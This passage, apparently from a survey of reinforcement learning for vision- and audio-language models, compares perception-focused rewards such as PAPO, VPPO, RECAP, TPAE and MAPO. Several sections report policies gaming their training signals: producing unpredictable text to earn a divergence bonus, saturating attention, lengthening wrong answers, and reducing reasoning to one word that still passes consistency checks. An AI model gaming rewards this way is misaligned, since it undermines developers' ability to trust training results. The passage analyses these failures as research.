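Wang and colleagues estimate the divergence from the sampled token as $r-\log r-1$, where $r$ is the token's probability with the real image divided by its probability with the masked one. For example, the café answer begins "Two red chairs stand by the window". If "Two" has a probability of 0.6 with the photograph and 0.2 with most of it blacked out, then $r=3$ and the estimate is $3-1.10-1=0.90$, which adds 0.018 to the objective at a weight of 0.02. A filler word with the same probability in both cases has $r=1$ and adds nothing.

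The standard estimate of this KL divergence uses the inverse ratio and would give 0.43 for "Two". The choice matters more for extreme tokens, such as one with $r=100$, where the published formula gives 94 and the standard one gives 3.6. A few such tokens can therefore easily dominate the published estimate.

With either formula, the bonus does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the photograph showed four chairs by the window, "Two" would still earn 0.90. Tokens that the real image makes less likely also earn a bonus, as do tokens in rollouts that the verifier marked wrong. Both probabilities come from the same parameters, so the policy can raise the bonus by making its answer more probable with the real image or less probable with the masked one. Only the first change could improve its answers.

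### How the bonus leads to collapse

The bonus helps up to a point and then ruins the model. These are averages of nine scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, without the entropy penalties in the first four rows:

| Weight of the bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 47.92 |
| 0.005 | 48.55 |
| 0.01 | 49.26 |
| 0.02 | 49.92 |
| 0.04 | 34.38 |

At 0.04, the entropy penalties did not prevent the collapse. Wang and colleagues examined a collapsed 7B model and found that its answers often began sensibly and then filled with unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, rated them about 18% less related to the question than a GRPO model's answers. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to earn the bonus by writing unpredictable text.

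Larger models appear more prone to collapse. Without entropy penalties, a weight of 0.02 gave the 3B model its best result but made the 7B model collapse. Two sizes don't establish a rule, but a developer using a larger model should start with a lower weight. Completely black images also cause collapse faster than partly masked ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a black image teaches the policy to react to whether a picture is present, regardless of what it shows.

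Several curves change as a run goes wrong. The perception loss drops sharply and the training reward collapses. The share of tokens that exceed the upper clipping limit keeps climbing, which Wang and colleagues describe as an early sign. Entropy rises with both the real and the masked image, and this observation led them to the two penalties. They compared four remedies on a 7B model with a weight of 0.02:

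| Remedy | Effect | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty towards the reference model | No collapse | 60.42 |
| Entropy penalty with the real image | No collapse | 61.12 |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image | Later collapse | Not reported |
| Both entropy penalties | No collapse | 61.66 |

The entropy penalties must be strong enough to prevent collapse. With both weights at 0.01, the run still collapsed late in training, while weights of 0.03 and 0.05 prevented it. Without a KL penalty towards the reference model, a bonus weight of 0.02 caused collapse even with both entropy penalties. Wang and colleagues recommend a bonus weight of 0.01 in that setting.

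A benchmark average can hide the problem. The run that collapsed late averaged 59.35, above GRPO's 58.78, even though seven of its nine scores had fallen, because its score for counting objects in synthetic scenes had risen from 73.94 to 92.50.

### How large the gain is

Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 17.5%. That figure is an average relative gain over a 7B model trained with DAPO, and the DAPO run had collapsed. Their appendices contain fairer comparisons at the same size:

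| Training method, 7B | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 |
| GRPO without the reference KL penalty | 61.30 | 61.47 |
| DAPO | 55.01 (collapsed) | 63.16 |
| DAPO with an entropy penalty | 62.27 | 63.16 |

The gain over the regularised DAPO run is 0.89 points, although the entropy penalty delayed that baseline's collapse without fully preventing it. In the second row the gain is only 0.17 points, so a developer could have had most of the 7B improvement over GRPO by deleting the reference penalty. Without that penalty, the bonus helped the 3B model more, raising its average from 50.18 to 53.15.

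Counting accounts for 1.76 points of the 2.88-point average gain in the GRPO result at 7B (first row). The average gain over the other eight scores is 1.27.

The bonus reduced perception errors by 30.5% when Wang and colleagues repeated their error count. On 60 questions where the GRPO model had misread the image, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly, misread the image again on 24% and made a different kind of mistake on 25%.

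The extra pass through the model lengthened each 7B training step from 259 to 367 seconds. On the 3B model, NoisyRollout, which mixes clear and noisy images during sampling, averaged 50.61, compared with 49.92 for PAPO. Combining the two methods raised the average to 51.89.

### Contrasting three images

A policy that changes its answer at every disturbance of the image would earn PAPO's bonus easily. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao and colleagues try to prevent this with a third version of the image, to which they add noise that leaves its content recognisable. Their objective is

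$$
\mathcal{J}=\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]-\lambda_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{noise}}]-\lambda_3\big(H[\pi_\theta^{\text{noise}}]+H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]\big).
$$

The first divergence rewards the policy for changing its predictions when part of the image is masked, and the second penalises it for changing them in response to harmless noise. In the café example, "Two" should become much less likely when the program masks the chairs but stay about as likely when the photograph is grainy. The entropy penalty discourages the policy from keeping the noise term low by spreading its probabilities evenly over all tokens.

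| Method, 7B | Six general benchmarks | Four medical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 70.4 |
| PAPO | 63.7 | 72.4 |
| Three images | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Gao and colleagues state that they reproduced every baseline in the same environment. However, all six of their general scores for the 7B PAPO model are within 0.1 points of those Wang and colleagues published. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely, so the models in the general column may have been trained in different setups. The medical column is better evidence, because Wang and colleagues published no medical scores.

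Five of the six general scores for DAPO also match, and they match the run that had collapsed. The same scores appear as the with-image results in the blind test discussed earlier, in which removing the images seemed to help the DAPO model slightly. If Gao and colleagues took the with-image scores from a collapsed model and ran the blind test on a healthier one, that would explain the apparent benefit of removing the images.

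### Training on the tokens that depend on the image

*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* uses the same kind of divergence to decide which tokens and answers the ordinary reward affects most. Its method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO), scores each token by how much masking the image changes the policy's next-token distribution, then updates the policy only on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens in each answer. VPPO also multiplies each answer's advantage by a factor that rises with the answer's dependence on the image, starting at 0.9 for the least dependent answer.

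The policy gains less from inflating this measure than it does under PAPO. A group of all-wrong rollouts still provides no learning signal, however strongly the rollouts depend on the image. But the scaling also applies to wrong answers, which has an odd side effect. A wrong answer's advantage of −0.82 becomes −0.74 if the answer hardly used the image, while an answer that relied on the image and misread it gets a harsher penalty.

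Tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained with DAPO, separate the parts:

| Tokens used in the update | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 55.0 |
| A random 40% | 54.8 |
| The 40% with the highest entropy | 55.7 |
| The 40% most dependent on the image | 57.1 |
| The same 40%, with scaled advantages | 57.5 |

The random selection shows that training on fewer tokens doesn't help by itself. High entropy works well for choosing tokens in text-only training, but it is a weaker guide here because the policy is often confident about tokens it reads from the image. For example, the "25" in an angle label can have low entropy even though it depends entirely on the diagram.

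These comparisons are fairer than PAPO's headline figure because the DAPO baseline has the same entropy penalty as the new method. At 32 billion parameters the gain is smaller, at 1.1 points (63.5 to 64.6). The paper's introduction reports a 19.2-point improvement, but this is over the untrained 7B model, and ordinary DAPO accounts for 16.7 points of it.

These gains conflict with *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, where a similar restriction made results worse. The share of tokens kept may partly explain the difference, since VPPO also did worse when it kept too few.

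### When attention to the image fades

A policy can use the image well at the start of an answer and then stop relying on it. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier position influences the next token. In correct answers, the share of attention on the image repeatedly rose again in short bursts, which they call visual revisits. In wrong answers, it more often faded after the start.

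They then changed the attention directly and measured accuracy on HallusionBench, whose questions tempt models to answer from expectation:

| Intervention | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Block attention to the image during revisits | −4.8 |
| Block it at random other positions | −1.2 |
| Boost it in failed answers where a revisit would be expected | +2.9 |
| Boost it at random positions | −0.6 |

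The policy therefore uses information from the image at these moments. The results also make it plausible that long reasoning can weaken perception, because a longer text gives the policy more chances to stop relying on the image.

Other evidence on length is weaker. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 547 tokens and correct ones 418. Harder questions could produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so the difference doesn't show that length causes errors. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped frontier models far less on perception than on text and symbolic tasks, but it still helped. An experiment would have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions to isolate the effect of length.

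RECAP uses revisits to distribute the reward. For each token, the program compares the attention on the image, $a_t$, with its average over the previous 16 tokens, $\bar a_t$:

$$
z_t=\frac{\max(0,\;a_t-\bar a_t)}{\bar a_t}.
$$

If the image's share jumps from an average of 0.10 to 0.25, $z_t=1.5$. The program rescales these values within each answer to a revisit score $s_t$ between about 0.05 and 0.95. It then passes the final reward backwards from the end of the answer, multiplying it at each token by a discount. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the discount is $0.97+0.012\,s_t$. The discount is closer to 1 at a revisit, so the tokens before it receive more credit. The advantage is this discounted reward minus a learned prediction of it.

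The mechanism seems surprisingly weak, since one strong revisit raises the credit of earlier tokens by only about 1.1%. The discount has a much larger effect. In a stretch without revisits, a token 100 places before the end receives about 5% of the reward, and one 400 places before the end receives less than 0.001%, whereas GRPO would give both the full advantage. A policy that describes the image at the start of a long answer therefore gets almost no direct credit for describing it correctly.

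Even so, the timing of revisits seems to matter. With a fixed discount of 0.97, the 7B model's HallusionBench score fell from 66.6 to 64.3. Replacing the revisit score with token entropy or two other measures of the model's internal state gave scores of 63.0 to 63.5, so varying the discount isn't enough by itself.

| Model | GRPO | VPPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.8 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
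| InternVL3-8B | 61.2 | 62.4 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.3 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8 | 70.2 | 72.9 |

The scores for the three smaller models are averages over eight random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 72B run trained only added parameters, about 0.6% of the total. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RECAP raised MathVista from 61.2 to 63.6 and MMMU from 42.5 to 42.7. VPPO scored slightly below GRPO on MathVista for all three smaller models, although its developers report gains in visual mathematics.

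Kang and colleagues also tested letting the policy optimise attention directly. RECAP normally prevents this by treating the revisit score as a fixed number during the update. Without that protection, attention to the image saturated within about 500 steps and HallusionBench accuracy fell by 4 to 7 points. The 7B model ended at 60.8, close to its 60.1 before reinforcement learning. Much as with PAPO's bonus, the policy increased the signal but read the image less well.

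### Sensitivity without correct reading

Divergence and attention, like *MIRL*'s scores for descriptions, show that an image affects an answer, but not that the policy has read the image correctly. If the policy confidently misreads a 35-degree angle as 85 degrees, masking the label makes "85" less likely, mild noise doesn't change the answer, and attention to the image may well peak as the policy writes "85".

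Zhang and Liao found signs that a policy can respond to an image without extracting the information needed to answer correctly. They collected 12,800 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 100 questions and compared each token's dependence on the image with its entropy. In correct answers, the tokens that depended most on the image had the lowest entropy, as if the image had resolved the model's uncertainty. In wrong answers, entropy stayed high regardless of how strongly a token depended on the image.

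Their training method, Token-level Perception-grounded Advantage Estimation (TPAE), uses both measures. For each distinct token, TPAE records the typical combination of dependence and entropy in the group's correct answers. It then measures how far each occurrence of the token lies from that norm, in standard deviations adjusted for the correlation between the two measures. If the distance exceeds 3.03, which should happen in about 1% of normal cases, TPAE lowers the token's advantage. At a distance of 4.03 it subtracts 0.23, so the advantage of a token in a correct answer would fall from +1.22 to +0.99. It never subtracts more than 0.5.

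| Model and algorithm | Without TPAE | With TPAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 43.86 | 47.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 44.97 | 48.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO | 58.32 | 60.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, DAPO | 58.85 | 61.35 |

On the same seven benchmarks, VPPO averaged 47.59 with the older 7B model, so TPAE's lead over simpler token weighting is about one point.

TPAE can catch hesitant misreadings, but it misses many confident ones. A token that appears in none of the correct answers has no norm, so TPAE doesn't change its advantage. If no correct answer contains "85", for example, the misread angle gets no extra penalty. Even if some correct answers contain "85", TPAE has little to distinguish a confident misreading from a confident correct reading.

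Three annotators checked 200 of the unusual tokens from wrong answers and classified 68.5% as perception errors and 18.8% as reasoning errors. Without the same check on ordinary tokens from those answers, the figures can't show how well the method singles out the mistakes.

There is some evidence that these methods improve how accurately models read images, as well as how sensitive they are to them. PAPO reduced perception errors, which were counted by hand. In Kang and colleagues' study, ten annotators compared answers to 100 questions without seeing the correct ones, and ranked RECAP's as the best supported by the image 62% of the time, against 24% for VPPO and 14% for GRPO. Pairs of images that differ in one fact, like those in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, would allow a stricter test. If one diagram shows 35 degrees and the other shows 85, a policy that is merely sensitive to the image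 will change its answer, but only one that reads both labels will get both answers right.

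## Training audio-language models

A policy can ignore a recording as easily as an image. When the recording contains speech, the policy can also take the shortcut of reducing it to a transcript and reasoning only about the words, which leaves out tone of voice, background sounds and music.

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions about short clips, and three benchmarks are common. MMAU covers speech, music and environmental sounds, and most teams report results on its 1,000-question "test-mini" portion. MMAR has 1,000 questions that require several steps of reasoning, some of them about mixtures of sounds. MMSU has 5,000 questions about spoken language, including pronunciation and tone.

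### Training on text alone

In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the gain from reinforcement learning depends on audio. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, to pick an answer option without writing any reasoning. They trained on AVQA, a set of about 40,000 questions about everyday videos, using the soundtracks without the images in some runs and only the text in others. They also trained on ARC-Easy, a set of text-only science questions.

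| Model and training | MMAU with audio | MMAU without audio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, untrained | 52.7% | 30.5% |
| AVQA with audio | 63.2% | 44.6% |
| AVQA, text only | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| ARC-Easy, text only | 60.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untrained | 65.9% | 49.3% |
| AVQA with audio | 68.6% | 51.7% |
| AVQA, text only | 65.6% | 49.2% |
| ARC-Easy, text only | 68.2% | 51.7% |

Qwen2.5-Omni gained 2.3 points from training on science questions and 2.7 from training on audio questions. The difference is four questions out of 1,000, and a single score near 68% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test is too small to rank the two training sets. The result for Qwen2-Audio is firmer because its gains are larger, at 7.5 points from science questions and 10.5 from AVQA with audio.

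Training with audio raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 14.1 points when it was tested without audio, which was more than the gain when it was tested with audio. The benefit of including the audio therefore shrank from 22.2 points to 18.6.

Rouditchenko and colleagues attribute most of Qwen2-Audio's improvement to better reasoning about text. Some of the improvement may instead come from the model learning to name one option clearly. The grader checks for the wording of an option, and without audio, the untrained model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

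Training Qwen2.5-Omni on AVQA with the audio removed did not improve it, probably because many AVQA questions can't be answered without the sound, so the reward depends mostly on luck, whereas science questions can be answered from their text. As with training vision-language models without images, a gain on the benchmark doesn't show that the model perceives better.

### Sorting questions by what the audio contributes

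*Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (He, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced AudioMCQ, a much larger training set of 571,118 multiple-choice questions. The language model Qwen3-235B wrote the questions from captions and annotations, with instructions to make them impossible for a language model to solve without the audio. The researchers then had three audio models answer every question with 30 seconds of silence in place of the recording. They labelled the audio's contribution to a question weak if at least two models answered correctly, and strong otherwise.

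Despite the instructions, 54.8% of the questions fell into the weak group. The share was 75.5% for questions from CompA-R, a dataset meant to require complex reasoning about audio, and 26.7% for TACOS questions, which ask when sounds occur.

The sorting is approximate because the models can guess. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two are right with probability $3(0.25)^2(0.75)+(0.25)^3=0.16$, so about one in six questions that require the audio would be put in the weak group.

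He and colleagues ran the same silent test on the benchmarks, averaging over five models. The models scored 49.8% on MMAU's test-mini portion (guessing would give 25.5%), 37.8% on MMSU (25.0%) and 36.6% on MMAR (29.3%). The MMAR average may be slightly too high, because one model's score appears as 46.5% in one place and 40.5% in another. With the lower figure, the average is 35.4%.

A model can therefore raise its MMAU score considerably by getting better at text, so developers should report the silent score beside the ordinary one. Comparing scores across versions of MMAU also requires care. A revision in May 2025 rewrote a quarter of the questions and answers. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 71.5% on the new version and 65.9% on the old one, a difference of 5.6 points, which is larger than many of the training gains in this field.

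He and colleagues used their two groups to divide the data between supervised training and GRPO, again without written reasoning:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMAU test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| GRPO on all questions | 78.1% | 63.0% | 70.2% |
| Supervised on mixed, GRPO on mixed | 74.2% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Supervised on weak, GRPO on strong | 78.2% | 65.3% | 69.3% |
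| Supervised on mixed, GRPO on strong | 76.4% | 67.0% | 71.7% |

On MMAU, sorting the questions produced one more correct answer out of 1,000 than plain GRPO. The MMAU scores are probably too high, because He and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using copies of the same test questions with the options reordered. On the other two benchmarks, which are fairer tests, GRPO on strong questions beat GRPO on mixed ones with the same supervised stage, by 2.1 points on MMAR and 2.5 on MMSU.

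This is a better result than *SeePhys Pro* got with physics problems selected for needing their images. But He and colleagues did not train on the strong questions with silent audio, and the equivalent control in *SeePhys Pro* showed the weakness of its selection.

### Scoring transcripts, labels and descriptions

The usual measure for transcription is word error rate,

$$
\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N},
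$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. A reward can then be 1 − WER. Suppose the speaker says "please meet me at the north gate at ten", which is nine words. If the policy writes "please meet at the north gate at two", it has deleted "me" and replaced "ten", so the WER is 2/9 = 0.22 and the reward is 0.78.

Like edit distance, word error rate (WER) counts every error equally. Dropping only "please" and changing only "ten" to "two" both earn a reward of 0.89, although the second mistake would send someone to the gate at the wrong time. The program also has to standardise spelling and numbers first, or it will count "10" as an error where the reference has "ten".

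Inserted words can push word error rate (WER) above 1. If the speaker says "yes" and the policy writes "yes I think so", the WER is 3 and a reward of 1 − WER is −2. Setting a floor of zero avoids extreme negative values, but then a transcript with three errors per reference word gets the same reward as a transcript with one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*, regard transcription and captioning as simple descriptive tasks that don't show what reinforcement learning can do. They prefer multiple-choice questions, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

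For classification, a rule compares the predicted label with the correct one, and the comparison needs to be strict. Rouditchenko and colleagues reward any response that contains the correct answer. Applied literally, this rule would accept "piano or guitar" when the answer is "guitar", and "female" when the answer is "male". Requiring an exact match prevents both errors but rejects "a dog barking" when the answer is "dog bark", unless the policy has to choose from a fixed list.

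Descriptions and opinions have no single correct wording, so they need a judge. In *MusicTwins*, Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) trained an open audio-language model, Audio Flamingo Next, to respond to music as a particular person would. The policy writes eight answers to each question, and a language model scores how well each agrees with what the person wrote. Only answers that score at least 4 out of 5 can get extra reward for matching the person's personality and writing style, so imitation can't make up for a wrong answer.

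The questions refer to "this piece" without naming it, which makes them harder to answer from general knowledge of a famous work. A policy could still guess from the written profile that someone who dislikes opera will dislike the recording, and a judge that compares answers with references would accept the guess.

### Checking the reasoning

Audio-Thinker (August 2025) added a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the final answer. *Escape the Language Prior* (Xiao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for its own version, in which a language model reads the reasoning and the answer and withholds the consistency reward only if the two disagree or the reasoning breaks off. A correct answer earns 2 points, the right layout 1 and consistency 1.

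The judge doesn't receive the recording, so it can't check whether the reasoning is true. "I hear barking, so the animal is a dog" is consistent even if the recording contains only a rooster. That answer still gets 2 points, half the maximum, for layout and consistency.

*Audio-DeepThinker* also rewards the content of the reasoning. One model writes a detailed caption of the recording, and another uses the caption, the question and the correct answer to write a reference chain of reasoning. During training, a language model scores how well the policy's reasoning matches the reference in its logic and main steps, and a second program measures how similar the two are in meaning. The policy receives this reward only when its answer is correct.

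The team compared the rewards on Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Before training, the model scored 70.1% on MMAR when answering without reasoning.

| Rewards in the first training stage | MMAR accuracy | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and layout | 70.5% | 49.2% |
| Also Audio-Thinker's rewards for consistency and for when to reason | 71.7% | 57.4% |
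| Also consistency and similarity to the reference | 73.1% | 64.3% |

The last two rows differ by 14 questions, and the table doesn't isolate the consistency reward. The quality score comes from a public competition and rates how logical and complete the reasoning is. The similarity reward promotes similar qualities, so we should expect some improvement in this score. Because the reference comes from a caption, the reward also repeats the caption's mistakes. If the caption omits a quiet siren, the model gets no extra reward for mentioning the siren in its reasoning.

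Ordinary GRPO adds multiple rewards together before computing advantages, which can lose information. When each reward is 0 or 1, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both total 1. *Audio-DeepThinker* avoids this by computing an advantage for each reward separately and then adding the advantages. If two of eight answers are correct and four have the right format, a correct but badly formatted answer gets 1.73 − 1 = 0.73, and a wrong but well-formatted one gets −0.58 + 1 = 0.42.

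### Does written reasoning help?

Writing out reasoning appeared to hurt performance in a March 2025 study by Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen2-Audio with GRPO on 38,000 AVQA questions, using one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that also asked for reasoning. The model scored 64.5% on MMAU with the first prompt and 61.1% with the second, and its scores were lower with reasoning on sound, music and speech. The reward checked only the answer and the tags, so it did not encourage reasoning about the recording.

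Sheng, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model in September 2025 (*Think Smart, Not Hard*), training only a small set of added parameters. Averaged over two training sets, the scores were 61.1% without required reasoning and 61.3% with it. They conclude that reasoning has a clear advantage on hard questions, but the gap on those 232 questions is 1.1 points, or two to three answers.

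*A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes an earlier prompting study with the opposite pattern, in which step-by-step reasoning helped on easy and medium questions but sometimes confused models on hard ones. When Sheng and colleagues trained all of Qwen2-Audio's parameters on AVQA, the model reached 65.2% with written reasoning. This was higher than both of Li and colleagues' results, so the details of training evidently matter as much as the prompt.

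Sheng and colleagues also tied the reward to length. A correct answer earns $e^{-kl}$ and a wrong one earns $-e^{-kl}$, where $l$ is the share of the maximum length that the answer uses and $k$ is large for easy questions and small for hard ones. A question counts as easy if at least six of eight rollouts are correct and as hard if fewer than three are. For example, if $k$ were 10 for easy questions and 2 for hard ones, a correct answer that used a tenth of the maximum length would earn 0.37 on an easy question and 0.82 on a hard one.

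When all eight answers are wrong, the longest gets the smallest penalty, so the policy learns to write longer wrong answers. The method's clearer benefit is shorter reasoning, as it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's MMAU score only from 69.4% to 70.2%, a gain of eight questions.

In November 2025, the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) offered an explanation for the earlier failures. Its developers, at the Chinese company StepFun, found that models reasoned about a transcript or an imagined caption instead of the sound. A model might call a song sad because the lyrics mention sadness, and not because of its minor key and falling melody. They blame supervised training on reasoning examples from text-only models. Their remedy is a cycle:

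1. Select questions about properties such as timbre, rhythm and pitch.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each.
3. Keep the correct, coherent answers whose reasoning mentions acoustic features.
4. Train the model on these answers, then apply reinforcement learning, and repeat.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for including reasoning. Without the reward for reasoning, the reasoning shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 within 60 iterations, and the MMAU score was 76.5% instead of 77.7%.

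The filter in step 3 checks whether the reasoning mentions acoustic features, not whether it describes them correctly. In a published example, the model describes a song's form as "AABA" but explains this as verse, verse, bridge and chorus, which would be AABC.

Step-Audio-R1 improved most over the company's previous model, Step-Audio 2, on problems that can be solved from the words alone. It scored 98.7% on Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken logic problems, compared with 59.1% for Step-Audio 2. On MMAU, which has more music and environmental sound, it scored 77.7%, compared with 78.0% for Step-Audio 2. These results are good evidence that reasoning helps with spoken problems, but much weaker evidence that it improves a model's perception of sound.

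The choice of questions also affected stability. Training was steady on questions that the model had answered correctly three to six times out of eight, but collapsed after iteration 50 on questions it had always failed. The developers suggest that many of the failed questions were impossible, such as naming a car's brand from its engine noise. But the average reward on these questions was 0.45 to 0.70. If that includes 0.2 for reasoning, 31% to 62% of the answers were correct, so many of the questions were solvable or easy to guess. Expanding the audio training set to 200,000 unfiltered questions brought no improvement.

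Heavy training on text also causes audio-language models to sometimes generate responses that wrongly state they cannot process audio. Step-Audio-R1's base model did this on 6.76% of 5,000 test questions about sound. Filtering such responses out of the training data reduced the rate to 2.63%, and training on 8,000 pairs of good and bad responses reduced it to 0.02%.

By April 2026, *Audio-DeepThinker* had raised Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's MMAR score from 70.1% to 74.0% without supervised reasoning examples. It trained the model first on basic questions about sounds, then on harder and more varied ones. Either stage alone slightly lowered the MMAU score, but using both in sequence raised it from 77.8% to 78.5%.

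Accuracy rose by 6.8 points on MMAR's music questions but fell from 52.8% to 46.0% on MMSU's reasoning questions about tone of voice and similar cues. Such cues may be hard to put into words, or the captions on which the reference reasoning was based may leave them out.

The reward for content seems to matter, because when Xiao and colleagues trained the same Instruct model with GRPO, the average length of its reasoning fell from 62.6 words to 1.75 over 996 steps, while accuracy on the training questions rose to 83%. By the end, the model wrote "sheep" as both its reasoning and its answer, which satisfies a layout check and a consistency check.

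Between the first of these studies and the last, developers moved from rewarding models for producing any reasoning to selecting or rewarding reasoning for its content. They also moved from a model of 8 billion parameters to one of 30 billion, so the change in results can't be credited to the rewards alone. The rewards' contribution is also in doubt because AudioMCQ, with a 7-billion-parameter model and no written reasoning, reached 78.2% on MMAU, almost the same as *Audio-DeepThinker*. On MMAR, AudioMCQ reached 67.0% and *Audio-DeepThinker* 74.0%, but the larger model also started 13.4 points higher. A fair test would train one model on the same questions with the best available rewards, once with reasoning and once without.

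Audio-language models can reason in internal states instead of words. *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) inserts a block of these states between the recording and the answer, and trains them to match the outputs of specialised audio models. This improved three audio-language models and took less time per question than written reasoning. But the block's length is fixed, so the model can't use more states for a harder question.

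### MAPO: weighting tokens by what the audio changes

Xiao and colleagues observed that attention to the recording fades as an answer gets longer, sometimes almost to zero. They call this late-stage modality collapse. The developers of ERNIE 5.0 suspected a gradual loss of multimodal ability over a training run, whereas this decline happens within a single answer. The remedy, Modality-Aware Policy Optimization (MAPO), adds two things to GRPO:

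1. The policy writes eight answers with the recording, and the verifier rewards them as usual.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the same question and answers without the recording. At each token, the program computes the entropy of this copy's predictions and subtracts the entropy of the policy's predictions with the recording. The result is $\Delta h_t$.
3. The program gives more weight in the GRPO update to tokens where $|\Delta h_t|$ is large.
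4. It adds a penalty for low attention to the recording. The penalty applies only to content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and it grows towards the end of the answer. It is ten times as strong for wrong answers as for correct ones, before scaling by the size of the advantage.

For an answer of $T$ tokens, the weight in step 3 is

$$
\omega_t=\min\left(T\,\frac{e^{|\Delta h_t|/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{|\Delta h_s|/\tau}},\;5\right),\qquad \tau=\log T,
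$$

where $s$ runs over all the tokens in the answer. The program then divides by the sum of the weights, so the total stays the same.

Suppose the question offers four animals. Without the recording, the model gives each a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is 1.39. With the recording, it gives "rooster" 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, so the entropy is 0.17 and $\Delta h_t$ is 1.22. In a 500-token answer, $\tau$ is 6.2, and "rooster" gets $e^{1.22/6.2}=1.22$ times the weight of a token that the recording doesn't affect. This weighting is mild compared with VPPO's, which drops 60% of the tokens.

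Entropy can also stay the same when the model's answer changes completely. If the wording of the question makes the model 97% sure of "dog" and the recording makes it 97% sure of "rooster", the entropy may be identical and $\Delta h_t$ zero. The divergence that PAPO uses for images would be large in this case.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, a version of the 30-billion-parameter model that already writes long reasoning. These are averages over MMAU, MMAR, MMSU and a harder benchmark called MMAU-Pro, each with three seeds:

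| Parameters trained | GRPO | Token weights only | Full MAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small added set | 69.48 | 70.46 | 71.39 |
| All | 70.95 | Not reported | 73.25 |

The untrained model averaged 70.2, so GRPO on its own improved it very little. MAPO scored 2.30 points higher than GRPO, far more than its spread of 0.09 points across seeds, though that spread reflects differences between training runs only if each seed was a separate run. MAPO took 11% longer to train than GRPO.

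*Audio-DeepThinker* scores higher on two of the benchmarks, but the starting model explains most of the difference:

| Method and starting model | MMAU test-mini | MMAR |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO from Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 77.8% | 70.8% |
| *Audio-DeepThinker* from Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| *Audio-DeepThinker* from Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 78.5% | 74.0% |

The two methods perform about equally when they start from the same model, but MAPO can't easily use the better starting model, the Instruct version. When Xiao and colleagues applied MAPO to it, the model still reasoned, in about 54 words, but its MMAU score fell from 76.5% to 75.9%. On MMSU, MAPO leads by 79.4% to 77.3%. The methods could also be combined, since one changes the reward and the other changes the weight of each token.

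MAPO's attention penalty increases attention to the recording but lowers training reward. Without the penalty, mean attention stayed near 0.025 and training accuracy reached 79.0%. With the penalty's weight at 0.1, attention rose to 0.36 and training accuracy was 76.8%. In the RECAP study of images, letting the policy optimise attention directly made it read images less accurately. MAPO still improved test scores, perhaps because its penalty falls mainly on content words in wrong answers.

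### Does fading attention mean lost information?

A drop in attention to the recording can be harmless. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so the recording's share tends to shrink as text tokens are added. If a recording occupies 100 positions and the model attends equally to everything, the recording gets 50% of the attention when there are 100 text tokens and 20% when there are 400.

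Xiao and colleagues corrected for this by comparing attention per position at the point where an answer stops describing the recording and starts evaluating the options. At this point, the untrained model's preference for audio positions over text positions fell by about 27%, while the MAPO model's rose by about 3%. The untrained model's attention to audio therefore fades by more than the growing text can explain.

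Even a real decline may be harmless, because the model has already described the audio in its answer. Once an answer contains "a rooster crows twice, then a door closes", the model can count the crows from the text. To test this, Xiao and colleagues took 200 MMAR questions that require the audio and gave the untrained model the recording while it began its answers. The model then continued from the same partial answers with and without the recording.

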